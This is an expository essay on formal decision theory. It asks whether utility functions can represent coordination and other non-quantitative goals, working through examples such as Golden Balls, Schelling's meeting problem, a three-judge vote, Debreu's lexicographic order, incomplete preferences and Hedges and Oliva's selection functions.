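# Coordination and other abstract goals in formal decision theory, and whether utility functions can represent them

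## Preferences, utility functions and the goal of coordinating

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, given what the agent wants and believes. Game theory extends it to situations where several agents choose and the result depends on all their choices. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, traces the field to the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann in the early twentieth century. He dates the breakthrough to 1944, when von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists have used game theory heavily since then, and biologists, political scientists and computer scientists now use it too.

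Both fields usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. When a company wants profit or a politician wants votes, the amount of profit or the number of votes can serve as that number. Other goals concern how one agent's choice fits the choices of others. A driver wants to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, and a voter may care less about who wins than about having backed the winner. For goals like these, it is not obvious what quantity, if any, increases when the agent succeeds.

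### Outcomes, rankings and payoffs

On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose a ball marked *Split* or a ball marked *Steal*. A list of one choice for each player, such as (*Split*, *Steal*) with Sarah's choice written first, is a strategy profile. The function that turns a strategy profile into an outcome is the outcome rule. On the show it works like this (amounts in dollars):

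| | Steven: *Split* | Steven: *Steal* |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarah: *Split*** | 50,000 each | Steven gets 100,000, Sarah nothing |
| **Sarah: *Steal*** | Sarah gets 100,000, Steven nothing | nothing for either |

The table lists what each player gets but not what either of them wants, so it doesn't settle whether Sarah should steal. If Steven steals, she leaves with nothing whatever she does, and if he splits, stealing doubles her money. Bonanno points out that it is invalid to conclude from this alone that she should steal, because the argument implicitly assumes that she cares only about her own winnings.

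A game theorist supplies that by adding a preference relation for each player, which ranks the outcomes by "at least as good as". The ranking is complete if the player can compare every pair of outcomes. It is transitive if a player who finds *x* at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, also finds *x* at least as good as *z*. Bonanno assumes both properties throughout his book. Completeness in particular is a substantial assumption, since a person may find two outcomes hard to compare.

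A selfish Sarah ranks getting the 100,000 herself first, the equal split second, and the two outcomes in which she gets nothing equal last. A fair-minded Sarah who also wishes Steven well might rank the equal split first, then her own 100,000, then Steven's, and the outcome in which nobody gets anything last. She does better by choosing *Split* whatever Steven does. The outcome rule is the same in both cases, so the difference in preferences alone removes the argument for stealing.

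A utility function is a way of writing such a ranking in numbers. For the selfish Sarah, 4 for taking everything, 3 for the equal split and 2 for each of the other two outcomes will do. So will 10, 5, 2 and 2, or 100, 27, 1 and 1, because all three lists put the outcomes in the same order and order is the only thing the numbers carry. Bonanno is blunt about this: a utility function of this kind does not measure anything, and to state that Alice's utility for Mexican food is 10 is to state nothing until someone adds her utility for another dish. (Choices between gambles ask more of the numbers, since the agent then has to rank uncertain prospects as well as sure outcomes.)

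A player's payoff from a strategy profile is the utility of the outcome to which the profile leads. If $f$ is the outcome rule and $U_i$ is player $i$'s utility function, the payoff from profile $s$ is

$$\pi_i(s) = U_i(f(s)).$$

The formula implies that two profiles that lead to the same outcome must give a player the same payoff. This requirement causes problems later, but it has no effect in *Golden Balls*, because each of the four profiles leads to a different outcome.

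The last basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can raise their own payoff by changing only their own choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe it as a kind of stability in which nobody wants to deviate, given what the others are doing. If both contestants are selfish, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 as above, the profile in which both split gives each of them 3. It is not an equilibrium, because either could get 4 by stealing. The other three profiles are all equilibria. When both steal, for instance, each gets 2, and Sarah would still get 2 if she alone switched to *Split*. Both contestants can therefore go home with no money in an equilibrium. If Sarah is fair-minded instead and Steven is still selfish, the only equilibrium is the one in which she splits and he steals.

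### Meeting in New York

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960, put a different sort of problem to his students. You have to meet a stranger in New York City tomorrow and neither of you can contact the other. Where do you go, and when? Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, use a version with only two possible places, Grand Central Terminal and the Empire State Building, in which each stranger gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't:

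| | Stranger 2: Grand Central | Stranger 2: Empire State |
|---|---|---|
| **Stranger 1: Grand Central** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stranger 1: Empire State** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both go to Grand Central. Each has 1, and either of them, switching alone, would stand at the Empire State Building with 0. So this profile is a Nash equilibrium, and the same check works for the profile in which both go to the Empire State Building. If they miss each other, each has 0 and could have had 1 by going where the other went, so neither of those profiles is an equilibrium. That leaves two pure equilibria, "pure" meaning that each player picks a place outright. (There is a third in which both strangers toss a fair coin. They then meet half the time.)

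Hedges and colleagues remark that the strangers have a qualitative motive, to coordinate, and that the ones and zeros in this table only encode whether they succeed. A goal is non-quantitative in this sense if the agent either achieves it or fails, with no partial success, even though the probability of achieving it can vary.

The same payoff table can represent a quantitative goal or a non-quantitative one. In the game of matching pennies, each of two players secretly turns a penny to heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the pennies match, player 2 wins if they differ, and the loser gives the winner a penny, so the payoffs of 1 and −1 are pennies gained and lost. Hedges and colleagues note that the same payoffs can represent a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to choose the same side as the kicker and the kicker wants to choose a different one. There the payoffs only mark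 who won, not an amount gained or lost.

A utility function can represent a goal that doesn't come in amounts, because an ordinal utility only ranks outcomes. Any two numbers will represent the strangers' goal, provided that meeting gets the higher one. This holds even when a stranger is unsure what the other will do. If meeting is worth *a*, missing is worth *b*, and the chance of a meeting is *p*, the average payoff is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which rises with *p* whenever *a* is greater than *b*. Maximising that average therefore means making a meeting as likely as possible, whichever two such numbers the analyst picks. If utility functions cannot represent some abstract goals, the reason must be something other than the lack of amounts.

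### Three judges and a winner

The example derives from John Maynard Keynes's *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936). Keynes likened professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* quotes the rest of the passage, in which the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes nearest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A sensible competitor therefore ignores her own taste and tries to guess other people's. The others do the same, so everyone is soon guessing "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some people reason at even higher levels.

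*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) reduces this to three judges and two contestants, A and B. The judges vote at the same time, and the contestant with the majority wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 each want only to have voted for the winner, whoever it is. A judge has either voted for the winner or not, whereas Keynes's readers could be nearer to the average choice or further from it. The goal is therefore non-quantitative, like that of the strangers in New York.

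With three judges and two options there are eight strategy profiles. In the table, 1 means that the judge got what he or she wanted and 0 means the opposite:

| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Winner | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A A B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A B A | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A B B | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B A A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B A B | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
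| B B A | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B B B | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome rule is majority vote, with two possible results, "A wins" and "B wins". These results are enough to describe judge 1, because assigning 1 to "A wins" and 0 to "B wins" gives the correct value in all eight rows of judge 1's column.

A utility function for judge 3 on these two outcomes consists of two numbers, one for "A wins" and one for "B wins". In the first row of the table, she voted for A and A won, so she is content. In the second, she voted for B and A won, so she is not. A utility function that represented her goal would have to put the first row above the second. But a payoff is the utility of an outcome, and both rows have the same outcome, so they get the same number whichever numbers we choose. The same problem arises for "B wins" in the last two rows, and for judge 2. Knowing only that A won is enough to tell whether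 judge 1 is pleased, but not whether the other two are.

The mismatch is even clearer if we hold the other two votes fixed. If judges 1 and 2 disagree, judge 3's vote decides the contest, so she fulfills her wish to have backed the winner whichever way she votes. Her choice matters to her only when judges 1 and 2 agree, because they have then already settled the winner. Judge 1 has an ordinary preference between the contestants, so his choice matters to him only when judges 2 and 3 disagree, because only then can his vote change the winner and make A win.

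Hedges and colleagues conclude that an ordering of these two outcomes cannot express what judges 2 and 3 want, and they go on to describe such judges by selection functions, which take a player's whole situation and return the acceptable moves. Their conclusion depends on listing the outcomes only as "A wins" and "B wins". In the 2015 paper the same group considers a longer list in which each of the eight voting profiles is a separate outcome, and on that list the ones and zeros above are valid utilities for all three judges. Whether anything is lost by lengthening the list is open to dispute, but the short list certainly leaves out how the judge voted, which the goal depends on.

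### Representing a goal and acting on it

A goal like this raises two questions that are easy to confuse when discussing coordination. The first is whether a utility function can represent the goal by assigning higher numbers to outcomes in which the agent succeeds than to those in which the agent fails. The second is whether having that utility function gives a player a reason to make the choice that coordinates.

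In the New York case, the answer to the first question is plainly yes. The second is much harder. Each stranger should go to whichever place, Grand Central or the Empire State Building, they think the other is more likely to choose, but the utility function gives them no reason to expect one rather than the other. Both strangers have this problem, so each is trying to guess the other's guess about their own guess, as in Keynes's newspaper competition but with only two entrants. The payoffs don't help either, because swapping the names of the two places leaves the table unchanged. Any argument from the payoffs for Grand Central is therefore an equally good argument for the Empire State Building.

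People do better at this than one would expect from the table. According to the American Economic Association, many of Schelling's students chose the same place and time in an informal survey, under the clock at Grand Central at noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning one that stands out as the natural answer without any prior arrangement. But the students were using what they knew about New York and each other, which isn't represented in the payoffs. The game called Hi-Lo breaks the symmetry by making one meeting place better for both players, but game theorists have still found it surprisingly hard to explain why each player, reasoning alone, should go there.

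The judges example shows that the right choice can also be clear when no utility function on the possible winners represents the goal. Suppose judge 3 sees the other two votes before casting her own, and both are for A. She should obviously vote for A, even though no utility function on "A wins" and "B wins" represents what she wants. If she couldn't see the other votes, she would have to guess, as the strangers do. Giving her a payoff for each of the eight voting profiles would supply the missing utility function, but she would still have to guess. So writing down a utility function for judge 3 doesn't show that she can work out how to vote, and the strangers' difficulty in working out where to go doesn't show that their goal has no utility function.

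## Which preferences a utility function can represent

The strangers in New York have a utility function, but Judges 2 and 3 do not, at least when the only outcomes are "A wins" and "B wins". Whether a goal can ever lack a utility function because it is non-quantitative depends on which rankings can be represented by numbers.

### Rankings of sure outcomes

A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of outcomes. One such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes on the list that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If *x* is better than *y*, then by transitivity *x* is at least as good as everything that *y* is at least as good as. *x* is also at least as good as itself, while *y* is not at least as good as *x*, so *x* gets the higher number. By similar reasoning, two equally good outcomes get the same number. The ranking must be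 complete because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the function would also rank pairs that the agent doesn't.

Of the eight voting profiles, the six that satisfy judge 3 each get an 8 under the recipe, and the other two each get a 2. These numbers put the profiles in the same order as her ones and zeros did. Ones and zeros can also represent any other goal that an agent either meets or fails to meet.

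Hedges and colleagues use the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 in the same way for someone who ranks A above B above C. They add that a complete and transitive ranking always has a utility function. This is true for finite lists and for infinite lists whose outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dean sketches the proof in *Utility Maximization 2*, which takes the outcomes one at a time and gives each a number that matches its place in the ranking so far. Such a number always exists because there is another real number between any two. But some rankings of larger sets have no utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found the same overly general claim in finance textbooks and called one version of it "totally false".

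The standard counterexample comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. Each outcome is a pair of real numbers. The agent prefers the pair with the larger first number, and looks at the second number only if the first ones are equal. This is the lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary orders words. It is complete and transitive. Suppose that some utility function *u* represented it. Then for any two real numbers *a* < *b*,

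$$u(a,1) < u(a,2) < u(b,1) < u(b,2).$$

So each real number *a* has its own interval, from *u*(*a*, 1) to *u*(*a*, 2), and no two of these intervals overlap. Every interval on the real line contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so each *a* would have its own rational number too. But there are fewer rationals than reals, because one can number the rationals 1, 2, 3 and so on but not the reals. Therefore *u* cannot exist.

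Both entries in Debreu's pairs are ordinary quantities, so the classic example of a ranking without a utility function is itself quantitative. It has no real-valued utility function because the real line cannot contain that many separate intervals. A richer number system removes this obstacle. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable ordering* (2015) supplies a large family of simple utility functions for this order, with values outside the real numbers. One such function might assign the pair (*a*, *b*) the utility *a* + *b*ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

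Debreu also proved a positive result, which is the starting point of *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022). On a well-behaved space such as the plane, a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if it is also continuous, meaning roughly that a small enough change in an outcome never reverses a strict preference. The lexicographic order is not continuous. It ranks (5, 2) above (5, 1), but lowering the 5 in (5, 2) by any amount, however small, reverses the preference.

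### Coordinate first, money second

Suppose one of the strangers in New York wants above all to meet the other, and cares about money only to break ties. Write an outcome as (*c*, *m*), where *c* is 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, and *m* is the stranger's gain or loss in dollars. This looks like Debreu's order, but it has a utility function:

$$u(c,m) = c + \frac{\arctan(m)}{\pi}.$$

The arctangent increases with *m* but stays between −π/2 and π/2, so the money term lies strictly between −½ and ½, however large the sum. Utility is therefore above ½ whenever the strangers meet and below ½ whenever they miss each other. A meeting that costs a million dollars has a utility of about 0.5000003, and a missed meeting with a million dollars in compensation has a utility of about 0.4999997. Within each group of outcomes, more money still means a higher utility.

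The function exists because the goal is all-or-nothing, so *c* has only two values and the function needs only two intervals of the real line. If the stranger wanted as much time as possible with the other person, and cared about money only when comparing meetings of exactly equal length, the first entry would be a real-valued quantity. Debreu's proof would then apply, and no utility function would exist.

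### What the numbers mean under risk

So far the stranger has known what each choice would lead to. People who try to coordinate usually don't know this, so they have to choose between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. Write α*p* + (1 − α)*r* for the lottery that leads to *p* with probability α and to *r* otherwise. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in a common modern form, are these:

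- Completeness and transitivity, as for sure outcomes but now applied to lotteries.
- Independence: *p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when α*p* + (1 − α)*r* is at least as good as α*q* + (1 − α)*r*, for every lottery *r* and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if *p* is better than *q* and *q* better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q*, and some mixture of *p* and *r* is worse than *q*. Both mixtures must give *p* and *r* some positive probability.

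*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) treats independence as arguably the central axiom. The paper notes that independence would be a bad rule for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, where the taste of one ingredient depends on the others. A lottery is different because its possible outcomes never occur together. When an agent chooses whether to mix *p* or *q* with *r* in a lottery, the choice makes no difference if *r* comes up. Otherwise, the agent gets whichever of *p* and *q* he or she chose.

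An agent who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. There is a function *u* on outcomes such that lottery *p* is at least as good as lottery *q* exactly when the average of *u* is at least as high under *p* as under *q*. This function is unique apart from adding a constant to every utility and multiplying them all by the same positive number.

The numbers therefore carry more than an order. In *Golden Balls*, the lists 4, 3, 2, 2 and 10, 5, 2, 2 described the same selfish Sarah. Under risk they describe two different people. On the first list the equal split lies halfway between getting everything and getting nothing, so Sarah would be indifferent between the split and a 50 per cent chance of everything. On the second list the split lies three eighths of the way up, and a 37.5 per cent chance would be enough. Utilities in this sense measure how much risk an agent will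 accept to get one outcome instead of another. They are not a measure of pleasure. (A goal that unfolds over many steps needs further axioms before a sum of rewards can represent it.)

A stranger who cares only about meeting ranks lotteries by the probability of a meeting, so the stranger's preferences satisfy all four axioms.

### Absolute priority breaks continuity

When money is included again, the stranger ranks lotteries by the chance of meeting and compares expected money only when the chances are equal. This ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the differences in chance and in expected money by the same factor, without changing their signs.

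Three outcomes show that the stranger's preferences violate continuity. The stranger ranks (met, 0) above (missed, 100), and (missed, 100) above (missed, 0). Consider a mixture that leads to (met, 0) with probability β and to (missed, 0) otherwise. Continuity requires this mixture to be worse than (missed, 100) for some β above zero. But every β above zero gives some chance of a meeting, while (missed, 100) gives none, so the stranger prefers the mixture even if β is one in a billion.

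The failure also appears in the utilities. Set *u*(met, 0) = 1 and *u*(missed, 0) = 0, and let *h* be the utility of (missed, 100). The mixture has an expected utility of β, so every positive β must exceed *h*, which means that *h* is zero or less. But (missed, 100) is better than (missed, 0), so *h* must also be greater than zero, and no real number meets both conditions.

This also applies to the arctangent formula, although it ranks the sure outcomes correctly. The formula gives (missed, 100) a utility of about 0.497, so someone who maximised its average would take the 100 dollars over a 40 per cent chance of meeting, which is not what the stranger wants. If the money term were divided by a thousand, that person would take the money only when the chance of meeting was below about one in 2,000. Dividing it further would lower that threshold, but never to zero.

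How much this matters depends on which lotteries the agent could face. Suppose every chance of meeting is a whole percentage and money ranges from 0 to 100 dollars. Then *u* = *c* + *m*/20,000 reproduces the priority ranking exactly, because the money term never exceeds 0.005 and any difference in the chance of meeting is at least 0.01. The representation fails only if the agent has to compare arbitrarily small differences in probability.

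It is also doubtful that many people have this preference. A person may sincerely say that meeting a friend comes before money, and still take 100 dollars rather than cross the city for a one-in-a-billion chance that the friend is there. That person gives meeting priority among sure outcomes but not under risk, and such a preference can satisfy all four axioms. Still, someone who would cross the city for any chance of meeting, however small, is not being illogical. Their ranking is definite, but describing it takes two numbers, the chance of meeting and then the expected money as a tie-breaker, and a single expected utility cannot represent both.

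### Options that the agent cannot rank

Completeness was controversial from the start. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who found it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. They also quote Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people should choose.

A stranger may care about both meeting and money but have no rate at which to exchange one for the other. This stranger finds neither (met, 0) nor (missed, 100) at least as good as the other, which is different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other, so the stranger would prefer (missed, 110) to (met, 0). But without an exchange rate, the stranger prefers (missed, 110) to (missed, 100) and can't rank either against (met, 0).

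Hedges and colleagues give an example with the same structure, where an agent prefers A to B but cannot rank C against either. They point out that the agent cannot directly maximise a utility function, since any number assigned to C would rank it above, below or level with A. Under their alternative rule, an option is acceptable if it is not worse than another available option. If all three of the stranger's options are available, (missed, 110) and (met, 0) are acceptable and (missed, 100) is not.

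The rule has a known weakness if the agent applies it to one swap at a time. The stranger may trade (missed, 110) for (met, 0), which is not worse, and then trade that for (missed, 100) on the same grounds. The rule permits both swaps, but together they leave the stranger ten dollars poorer. A defender of incomplete preferences can reply that a sensible person remembers the first swap and declines the second, but then what is acceptable depends on earlier choices as well as preferences.

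In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that drops the axiom. In his theory, a preferred lottery always has a higher expected utility, but the converse need not hold. For the stranger's three options, the utility function could assign 1 to (missed, 100), 2 to (missed, 110), and either 1.5 or 7 to (met, 0). Both assignments are consistent with the stranger's preferences, but one cannot tell from the numbers which pairs the stranger is unable to rank.

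Several functions together keep that information. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. One outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every number in the list. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. For the stranger, the list is *c* and *m*. The outcome (met, 0) scores higher on the first and (missed, 100) scores higher on the second, so neither is at least as good as the other.

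Ok's own results cover preferences that are "not too incomplete" and give functions with some degree of continuity. If continuity isn't required, every transitive ranking in which each outcome is at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of functions. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) credits this result to Evren and Ok. To construct the set, define for each outcome *x* a function that is 1 for the outcomes at least as good as *x* and 0 for the rest. If *y* is at least as good as *z*, then by transitivity *y* scores 1 wherever *z* does. Conversely, if *y* scores at least as high as *z* on every function, it does so on the function defined for *z*. Since *z* is at least as good as itself, it scores 1 on that function, so *y* does too, which means that *y* is at least as good as *z*.

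Each function in this construction represents the all-or-nothing goal of reaching something at least as good as *x*. Any transitive ranking is therefore equivalent to a possibly very large collection of such goals. Debreu's lexicographic order has such a representation, but not a finite one. If finitely many functions represented a complete ranking, their sum would be an ordinary utility function for it, and Debreu showed that the lexicographic order has none. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, notes that finitely many functions suffice whenever there are finitely many outcomes, and gives a ranking of six options that needs three.

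The main result for choices under risk is due to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004). As Leonetti states their theorem, lottery *p* is at least as good as lottery *q* exactly when *p*'s expected utility is at least as high as *q*'s for every function in some set. With finitely many outcomes, such a set exists if every lottery is at least as good as itself and the ranking satisfies transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. The set is like a committee whose members all have complete preferences and which ranks two lotteries only when it is unanimous. Leonetti's example is someone buying a car who has to consider price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

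The set of utility functions is unique only in a loose sense, because different sets can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the function *c* + *m* to the stranger's *c* and *m* leaves the represented preferences unchanged, since a lottery that does at least as well as another on both *c* and *m* also does at least as well on their sum.

A set of utility functions cannot represent the preferences of the stranger who gives meeting absolute priority. McCarthy and colleagues show that any ranking with such a representation must satisfy a continuity condition that they trace to Aumann. If every mixture that gives *x* a positive chance, and leads to *y* otherwise, is better than *z*, then *y* must be at least as good as *z*. The stranger's ranking violates this condition when *x* is (met, 0), *y* is (missed, 0) and *z* is (missed, 100). Every such mixture is better than (missed,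 100), but (missed, 0) is not at least as good as (missed, 100).

The same two criteria, the chance of meeting and the expected money, can thus produce very different rankings of lotteries:

| How the stranger combines them | (met, 0) or (missed, 100)? | Axiom that fails | What represents the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades them off at a fixed rate | Depends on the rate | None | One expected utility |
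| Puts meeting first at any odds | (met, 0) | Continuity | Two numbers, the second only a tie-breaker |
| Has no rate of exchange | Cannot rank them | Completeness | A set of two expected utilities |

The goal of meeting is equally non-quantitative in all three rows of the table, so being non-quantitative cannot be what prevents a single utility function from representing a preference. The obstacles in the table are incompleteness and absolute priority under risk. Judges 2 and 3 face neither, because each can rank all eight voting profiles and has no second aim to weigh against backing the winner. Their obstacle, described earlier, is that their goal depends on more than the outcome.

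## Selection functions and the goal of voting for the winner

Judge 3 wants to have voted for the winner. No ranking of "A wins" and "B wins" can express this goal, so Hedges and colleagues describe her with a selection function, which returns the moves she finds acceptable in her situation.

### From proof theory to economics

The method comes from proof theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies the structure of formal proofs. Logicians can read some proofs as computer programs, and discovered that certain very complex proofs correspond to programs that compute equilibria of a generalised kind of game. The logician Clifford Spector invented an older tool in this area, bar recursion. *A Constructive Interpretation of Ramsey's Theorem via the Product of Selection Functions* (2012) calls bar recursion "rather abstruse" and instead uses an equivalent construction by Martín Escardó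 and Paulo Oliva, the product of selection functions. Escardó and Oliva had introduced selection functions in their general form in a 2010 paper that also made the first link to game theory.

Oliva and Jules Hedges, both computer scientists, then brought the method to economics with Evguenia Sprits (listed as Shprits or Winschel on some of the papers), Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a single decision-maker. The original selection functions picked exactly one move, but the economic version returns a set of moves because an agent may find several equally acceptable.

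A higher-order function takes another function as its input. Taking a maximum is higher-order because its input might be a price list, which is a function from goods to prices. Its output is the highest price on the list. Squaring is not higher-order, since it turns a number into a number. Mathematicians write *X* → *Y* for the set of all functions from *X* to *Y*, so the maximum has the type (*X* → ℝ) → ℝ, where ℝ stands for the real numbers. The part in brackets describes the input, a function from *X* to numbers, and the final ℝ describes the output, a single number.

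### Contexts, selection functions and quantifiers

Let *X* be the set of moves open to an agent and *R* the set of possible outcomes. A context is a function *p* : *X* → *R*, where *p*(*x*) is the outcome that move *x* would lead to, with everything else held fixed. If a traveller choosing between flights cares only about the fare, the price list is all the context she needs. If she also cares about the number of stops, each outcome has to be a pair consisting of the fare and the number of stops. The analyst chooses what goes into *R*, and the argument about judge 3 depends on that choice.

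A selection function has the type

$$\varepsilon : (X \to R) \to \mathcal{P}(X).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(X)$ is the set of all subsets of *X*. In words, a selection function takes a context and returns the moves that the agent finds acceptable in it. A quantifier has the type

$$\varphi : (X \to R) \to \mathcal{P}(R),$$

so it also takes a context but returns the acceptable outcomes. The name comes from logic. The quantifiers "for some *x*" and "for all *x*" each take a statement about the members of *X*, which may be true of some and false of others, and return a single verdict of true or false.

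A quantifier can include unreachable outcomes. For example, an agent might regard receiving a million dollars as the only good outcome when no available move leads to it. To rule this out, one can require a selection function that attains the quantifier, meaning that it always returns at least one move and every move it returns leads to an acceptable outcome.

We can easily convert either description into the other. We get a quantifier from a selection function by collecting the outcomes of the acceptable moves, and a selection function from a quantifier by collecting all the moves that lead to acceptable outcomes. Neither description allows for degrees of acceptability.

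### Three rules for choosing a flight

Suppose there are three flights. The direct one costs $300, one with a single stop costs $200, and one with two stops costs $250.

A traveller who maximises utility has a function *u* on outcomes and accepts the moves whose outcomes have the highest utility:

$$\varepsilon(p) = \{x \in X \mid u(p(x)) \ge u(p(x')) \text{ for all } x' \in X\}.$$

This is the arg max, applied to the utilities of the outcomes. If each stop is as bad for her as paying another $150, the flights effectively cost her $300, $350 and $550, so she accepts only the direct one.

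Another traveller prefers lower fares and fewer stops but has no rule for trading one off against the other. His preferences form a partial order, which can leave pairs unranked, so his selection function returns every move except those whose outcome is worse than another available one. He rejects the two-stop flight because it costs more and has more stops than the one-stop flight. He accepts the other two flights, which he can't rank.

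The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficer with a budget of $260 accepts both the $200 and the $250 flight, although the second is more expensive and has more stops. (If every flight were over budget, the rule would need an extra provision, such as accepting all of them.) Hedges and colleagues model satisficing slightly differently, by fixing an ideal move and accepting every outcome within a set distance of the one it leads to. The selection function they pair with this quantifier returns only the ideal move, so the tolerance applies only to outcomes.

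The same framework covers rules that don't look like maximisation, such as always ordering the second most expensive wine. But the three travellers differ from judge 3 in that each would accept both or neither of two flights with the same fare and number of stops.

### Backing the winner as a fixed point

A judge votes for A or B, and the result is A or B, so her moves and the outcomes form the same set *X* = {A, B}. Her vote is for the winner exactly when *p*(*x*) = *x*, that is, when voting for *x* leads to *x* winning. Such an *x* is a fixed point of *p*. Judge 3's selection function returns the fixed points:

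$$\mathrm{fix}(p) = \begin{cases} \{x \in X \mid p(x) = x\} & \text{if there is such an } x,\\ X & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line is a convention for contexts that have no fixed point. Without it, the function would return the empty set in those contexts, and the judge would have no acceptable vote although she has to cast one. Hedges and colleagues reason that if no choice is good, she is equally happy, or equally unhappy, with all of them.

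There are only four functions from {A, B} to itself, so we can check every possible context:

| Context | Votes of the other two | Winner if she votes A | Winner if she votes B | Votes she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One each | A | B | A and B |
| Always A | Both for A | A | A | A only |
| Always B | Both for B | B | B | B only |
| Swap | Cannot arise under majority rule | B | A | A and B |

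The first three rows are the cases described earlier, in which her vote either decides the contest or makes no difference. Hedges and colleagues point out that the swap never arises under majority rule but would arise under minority rule, where the contestant with fewer votes wins. If the other two judges split their votes, her vote would give her choice a majority and make it lose.

In the first and last rows, Judge 3 accepts both votes, but she is certain to succeed in the identity context and certain to fail in the swap. Under this convention, the selection function returns the same set in both cases, so its output does not show whether she achieves her goal. Payoffs of 1 for success and 0 for failure would distinguish the two cases.

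### No utility function over the winners gives this rule

The earlier argument about judge 3's payoffs also applies to contexts. Suppose that maximising some utility function *u* on the two outcomes gave the votes in the last column of the table. In the context where A always wins,

$$u(p(\mathrm{A})) = u(\mathrm{A}) = u(p(\mathrm{B})).$$

A judge who maximises *u* must therefore accept both votes. Judge 3 accepts only the vote for A, so no such *u* exists.

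This proof needs only one ordinary context, in which the other two judges both vote for A. It also doesn't rely on utilities being real numbers. Some preferences that no single utility function can represent can still be represented by a set of functions, by a second number that breaks ties, or by values outside the real line. None of these works for judge 3, because they all compare outcomes, and "A wins" can't be better than itself.

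A weaker standard for representing judge 3's goal would require only that every vote she accepts maximises utility, even if other votes do too. A function that gives both results the same utility meets this standard for any goal. It would also permit judge 3 to vote for B when A is sure to win, which she wants to avoid.

### Closed selection functions

The proof relies on a general property that Hedges and colleagues call closedness. A selection function is closed if it never accepts one move and rejects another that leads to the same outcome. Formally, whenever it accepts a move *x* in a context *p*, it also accepts every move *x*′ with *p*(*x*′) = *p*(*x*).

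Maximising a utility function over outcomes always gives a closed selection function. If *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*′), then *u*(*p*(*x*)) = *u*(*p*(*x*′)), so if one of the two moves maximises utility, so does the other. The fixed-point function is not closed when there are two or more contestants. In a context where A always wins, A is the only fixed point, although a vote for any other contestant leads to the same outcome.

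Closed selection functions are also exactly those that are unchanged by translation into a quantifier and back. The quantifier keeps only the acceptable outcomes, and translating back accepts every move that leads to one of them. For judge 3, the quantifier returns both outcomes in the identity and swap contexts, A alone when A always wins, and B alone when B always wins. In each case these are all the outcomes that can occur, so translating back makes both votes acceptable in every context. A judge who didn't care about anything would behave the same way, so describing judge 3 by acceptable outcomes loses her goal completely. Hedges and colleagues therefore say that a selection function describes such an agent better than a quantifier does.

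The same papers give more weight to another property, context-dependence. A quantifier is context-independent if its output depends only on which outcomes are available, and context-dependent if its output also depends on which moves lead to them. Suppose someone likes three beaches equally, and one highway leads to the first, two to the second and three to the third. To lower the risk of being stuck in traffic, she goes to the beach with the most highways. If engineers rerouted the highways so that a different beach had the most, she would go there instead, even though the same three beaches were available.

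Hedges and colleagues present the fixed-point function as their main example of context-dependence, and in general it is context-dependent. With three contestants, for example, all three can win both in the identity context and in a context that swaps A and B but leaves C alone, yet all three are fixed points in the first context and only C is in the second. But with only two contestants and the convention above, the fixed-point quantifier always returns the available outcomes, so it is context-independent. The failure of closedness, not context-dependence, therefore rules out a utility function for judge 3.

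Utility functions can fail to represent other goals too. Suppose someone wants to earn as much as possible by honest means, and the most she can earn is $1,000, either honestly or dishonestly. She accepts the honest move and rejects the dishonest one, so her selection function isn't closed and no utility function over sums of money represents it. Hedges and colleagues model such a person with a quantifier that accepts the largest sum she can earn honestly. This quantifier has the same weakness as the one for judge 3, because the set of all moves that lead to that sum includes the dishonest one.

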